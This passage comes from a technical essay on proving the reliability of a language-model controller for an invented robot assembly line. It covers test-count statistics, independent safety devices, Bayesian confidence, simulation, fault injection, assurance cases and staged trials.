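However, the engineer also has to show that the share of dangerous errors is that low. Showing this by counting alone would take 3,000 errors, none of them dangerous. A model that makes one error every 1,000 hours would take 3 million hours to make that many, which is again 342 years.

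Analysis of the line can supply the missing evidence. If the risk assessment shows that only the unloading command could hurt someone, the engineer can test only the 120 unloading decisions made each hour and ignore the other 1,800. The number of decisions to test falls from 5.8 billion to 360 million, which shortens testing in simulation. Testing on the real line takes just as long as before, because the robots still unload only 120 parts an hour.

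### When two things must fail together

An independent protective device helps far more. Suppose the model commands robot 4 to unload a housing that has no screws 0.058 times an hour, as in the earlier example, and a device that senses the screws fails to block the command with probability q. The dangerous failure rate is then 0.058 × q per hour, which meets the limit if q is below 1.7 × 10⁻⁵. By the rule of three, the engineer must test the device about 174,000 times without a failure. At one test every ten seconds, that takes 20 days.

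The device's safety rating would still have to be based on its design and the failure rates of its parts. But the calculation shows why it makes sense to test a simple device thoroughly and assume very little about the model.

The multiplication is valid only if the device is no more likely to fail when the model is wrong than at other times. A device that reads the line state instead of sensing the screws, like the interlock in the dry-joint example, fails this condition. If a tenth of the model's dangerous commands came from false entries of "screws driven", the device would let through 0.0058 dangerous commands an hour, which is 5,800 times the limit, even if it had passed every test in which the record was correct.

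Experience with ordinary software suggests that such overlap is common. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too, even if the programmers worked separately.

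Testing is a poor way to establish independence. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably reveal no coincident failure, and an engineer who assumed independence would calculate a coincident failure rate over 300 times too low. The evidence has to come mainly from design features, such as a separate sensor, power supply and program. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, recommend keeping the number of interacting components low and their interactions simple enough to model.

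### Giving credit for earlier evidence

One reply to the 1993 papers is that engineers know something about a program before they test it. A PLC program may have run for years on other lines, and an engineer may have proved some of its properties. Bayesian statistics can combine such evidence with test results, but the answer depends on the numbers the engineer chooses to represent the initial belief.

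Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only as much belief as the evidence supports and assumes the worst about the rest. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of an assessor who is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to show that it fails at most once in 10,000. In the worst case, the good systems only just meet the stricter figure and the bad ones only just miss the looser one. After n successes, the assessor's confidence is

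θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ],

where θ is the initial confidence, ε the stricter figure and b the looser one. Confidence reaches 95% after about 20,500 tests, compared with 30,000 by the rule of three.

Prior confidence in the model reduces the testing needed only modestly. An assessor who was 75% sure that the model failed dangerously less than once in 10 million hours would still need about 234 years of operation to be 95% sure that it met the limit for level d. Such a belief would also be hard to justify for a newly trained language model.

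Salako and Zhao found that when there is doubt about whether the tests are independent, confidence in the software can eventually fall as failure-free tests accumulate, because it becomes more plausible that the tests are too easy or that failures are going unnoticed. Confidence doesn't fall this way if the software might be completely free of faults. It is reasonable to hope for a complete absence of faults in a short program that checks three rules, but not in a language model.

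### Faster tests in simulation

Simulation removes the limit on testing speed. At 0.8 seconds per answer, one graphics card would need 146 years for 5.8 billion decisions, but 1,000 cards could finish in under two months. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper. They accept that fast computers have made very long tests feasible, and say they never set a fixed limit on what testing can show. They argue that the remaining doubt concerns the test equipment and the means of deciding whether an answer is right.

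For a robot line, the main doubt is whether the simulated situations match the real ones in kind and frequency. Suppose that one decision in 10 million involves a situation missing from the simulator, such as a half-blocked nozzle that lays a thin bead of adhesive. This would happen on the real line only about once in seven months, but that is still nearly 200 times as often as the failures the test is supposed to rule out. A perfect score in simulation would therefore not support the claim.

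Simulation is more useful for finding errors than for proving their absence. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three models on school mathematics problems whose names and numbers they could vary. Failures clustered heavily. In one problem about sugar and water, 86% of the failures of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model occurred when the ratio had 1 cup of water, because the model then converted cups to teaspoons.

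The team used early failures to decide which inputs to test more often, then weighted the results to correct for the uneven sampling. For the same precision, this reduced the number of test inputs by a factor of up to 17 for the Qwen model and 156 for a larger Google model. Engineers could use the same method to search for combinations of station, fault and product that cause a task controller to fail.

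The method can't find failures outside the variations that the engineers programmed. Kim and colleagues tested a million inputs without a failure, but even that gave an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate, at 99% confidence. At the pace of the four-robot line, a failure rate at that limit would mean one failure every 98 hours.

### Injected faults and exhaustive tests

In fault injection, engineers cause a fault on purpose and check that the line responds correctly. They might block the adhesive nozzle, unplug a sensor, delay a reply or enter a false record. If engineers deliberately leave the adhesive off 300 housings and the line stops all of them before the press, fewer than 1% of such housings should get through. The test doesn't measure how often nozzles block in normal production, and it covers only faults that someone thought of. But it produces in an afternoon rare events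 that might take months to occur in a normal trial.

If the line has few enough states, engineers can test all of them and need no statistics. The stations on the invented line have 625 combinations of conditions. With three states of the shared zone and four robots that might need a decision, that makes 7,500 prompts, which a model could answer in 100 minutes. If the software and settings stay fixed and the model always picks the most likely token, the engineer would know every answer it would give.

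The engineer could also save those answers in a table, load the table into the PLC and remove the model. Exhaustive testing therefore works best for tasks where a live model is least useful. If the prompt also contains error messages or notes from the last shift, there are far too many possible prompts to test. Exhaustive testing is better suited to the pre-execution check, which needs only a few fixed facts.

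### What a change does to the evidence

Statistical evidence of reliability applies only to the system that was tested and the way it was used during testing. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) reports that the generally recommended methods treat earlier results as invalid after any change to the system or its use. For a task controller, new weights or a new prompt change the system, and a new product changes how it is used.

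Suppose the factory updates the model every three months. Even if a version runs day and night without a dangerous failure, that record supports only an upper limit of about 0.0014 dangerous failures an hour (3 ÷ 2,160 hours). This is about 1,400 times the maximum allowed for level d, and the count of test hours restarts with the next version.

Some of the evidence from testing a system still applies after a change that almost certainly makes the system safer. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent monitor that can only trigger a safe action. The new system should fail only in situations where the old one would have failed too. If an assessor is 90% sure that a change is of this kind, an extremely long record with the old system can justify 90% confidence in the new one from its first day of use.

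Adding a screw sensor to the line might qualify, but a retrained model would not, because it can fail on cases the previous version handled correctly, even if its average score is higher.

### An assurance case for the four-robot line

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. It starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller ones until each rests on something that an engineer can inspect or test. A good case also lists what would make each claim false. For the version of the line with a walkway under the conveyor, the main claim might be that no order of operations the model can command will injure anyone. Part of the case could look like this:

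| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers have found every dangerous sequence | A search of all permitted commands | An operation missing from the description of the line |
| The net catches any falling end plate | Strength calculations and drop tests | A new product with a heavier plate |
| The model can't alter the safety equipment | Separate wiring and failed attempts to gain access | A connection that someone adds during maintenance |
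| Guards keep people away from the robots | Inspections and tests of the guard switches | A bypassed switch |

All of these claims survive a model update. A separate case for product quality could use the fault-injection results for dry joints.

The argument itself may be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as systems whose safety assessments were badly mistaken. Strigini (2025) illustrates the effect of such doubt with invented figures for airliners. If 90% of newly certified aircraft models have an accident probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight and the other 10% have 10⁻², a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about 10⁻³ per flight, nearly all of it from the less safe 10%.

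On the invented line, 0.058 plates fall an hour. If there is a 1% chance that the net is useless, the expected rate of plates landing on the walkway is 0.00058 an hour, which is 580 times the limit for level d. A test could soon reveal a useless net, because in 200 hours of operation with the walkway closed, about 12 plates would land on it.

### A trial in stages

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, propose introducing a new system on a small scale and expanding its use as safe operation accumulates. For the four-robot line, the stages might be as follows:

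| Stage | Who decides | What a run without errors would support |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 recorded cases kept out of training | Nobody, since the test uses only text | Fewer than 1 wrong answer in 1,000 on similar cases |
| 160 hours of recommendations | The PLC | Fewer than 1 wrong recommendation in 100,000 |
| 160 hours of control with the walkway closed | The model, subject to all checks | A similar error rate when the model has to live with its own decisions |
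| 2,000 hours of normal production | The model, subject to all checks | Fewer than 1.5 wrong decisions in 1,000 hours |

These figures assume that the model's decisions are independent, which is optimistic when thousands of housings are nearly identical. Engineers should therefore apply the rule of three to each kind of situation separately. If the press jams 12 times during a stage and the model responds correctly every time, its error rate on jams could still be as high as 22%.

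In the recommendation stage, the software records what the model would have done while the PLC runs its fixed sequence. A wrong recommendation doesn't affect the robots, so this is the safest stage for finding the model's errors on real equipment. But the robots never carry out recommendations that differ from the PLC's choice, so an engineer has to work out what would have followed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes the same difficulty with a monitor that makes a car brake: a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. Assessors can use detailed records to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, but the result depends on the simulation they use.

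Salako and Muhammad also show that counting failures without recording their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to be cautious. The trial's log should therefore include the type of each error, such as a needless `wait` or an attempt to enter an occupied zone.

The fixed sequence also keeps the line in familiar states during this stage, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. Only the third stage tests whether it can. Before that stage begins, the factory should decide how many rejected commands and needless stops it will accept, and which errors will return the model to only making recommendations. If engineers retrain the model to correct an error, the count starts again.

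Engineers can also use the recommendation stage to judge whether the model is commercially worthwhile. For each stoppage, they can estimate whether the model's advice would have shortened it. If the advice would rarely have helped, the factory can end the trial at that stage and leave the PLC in charge.
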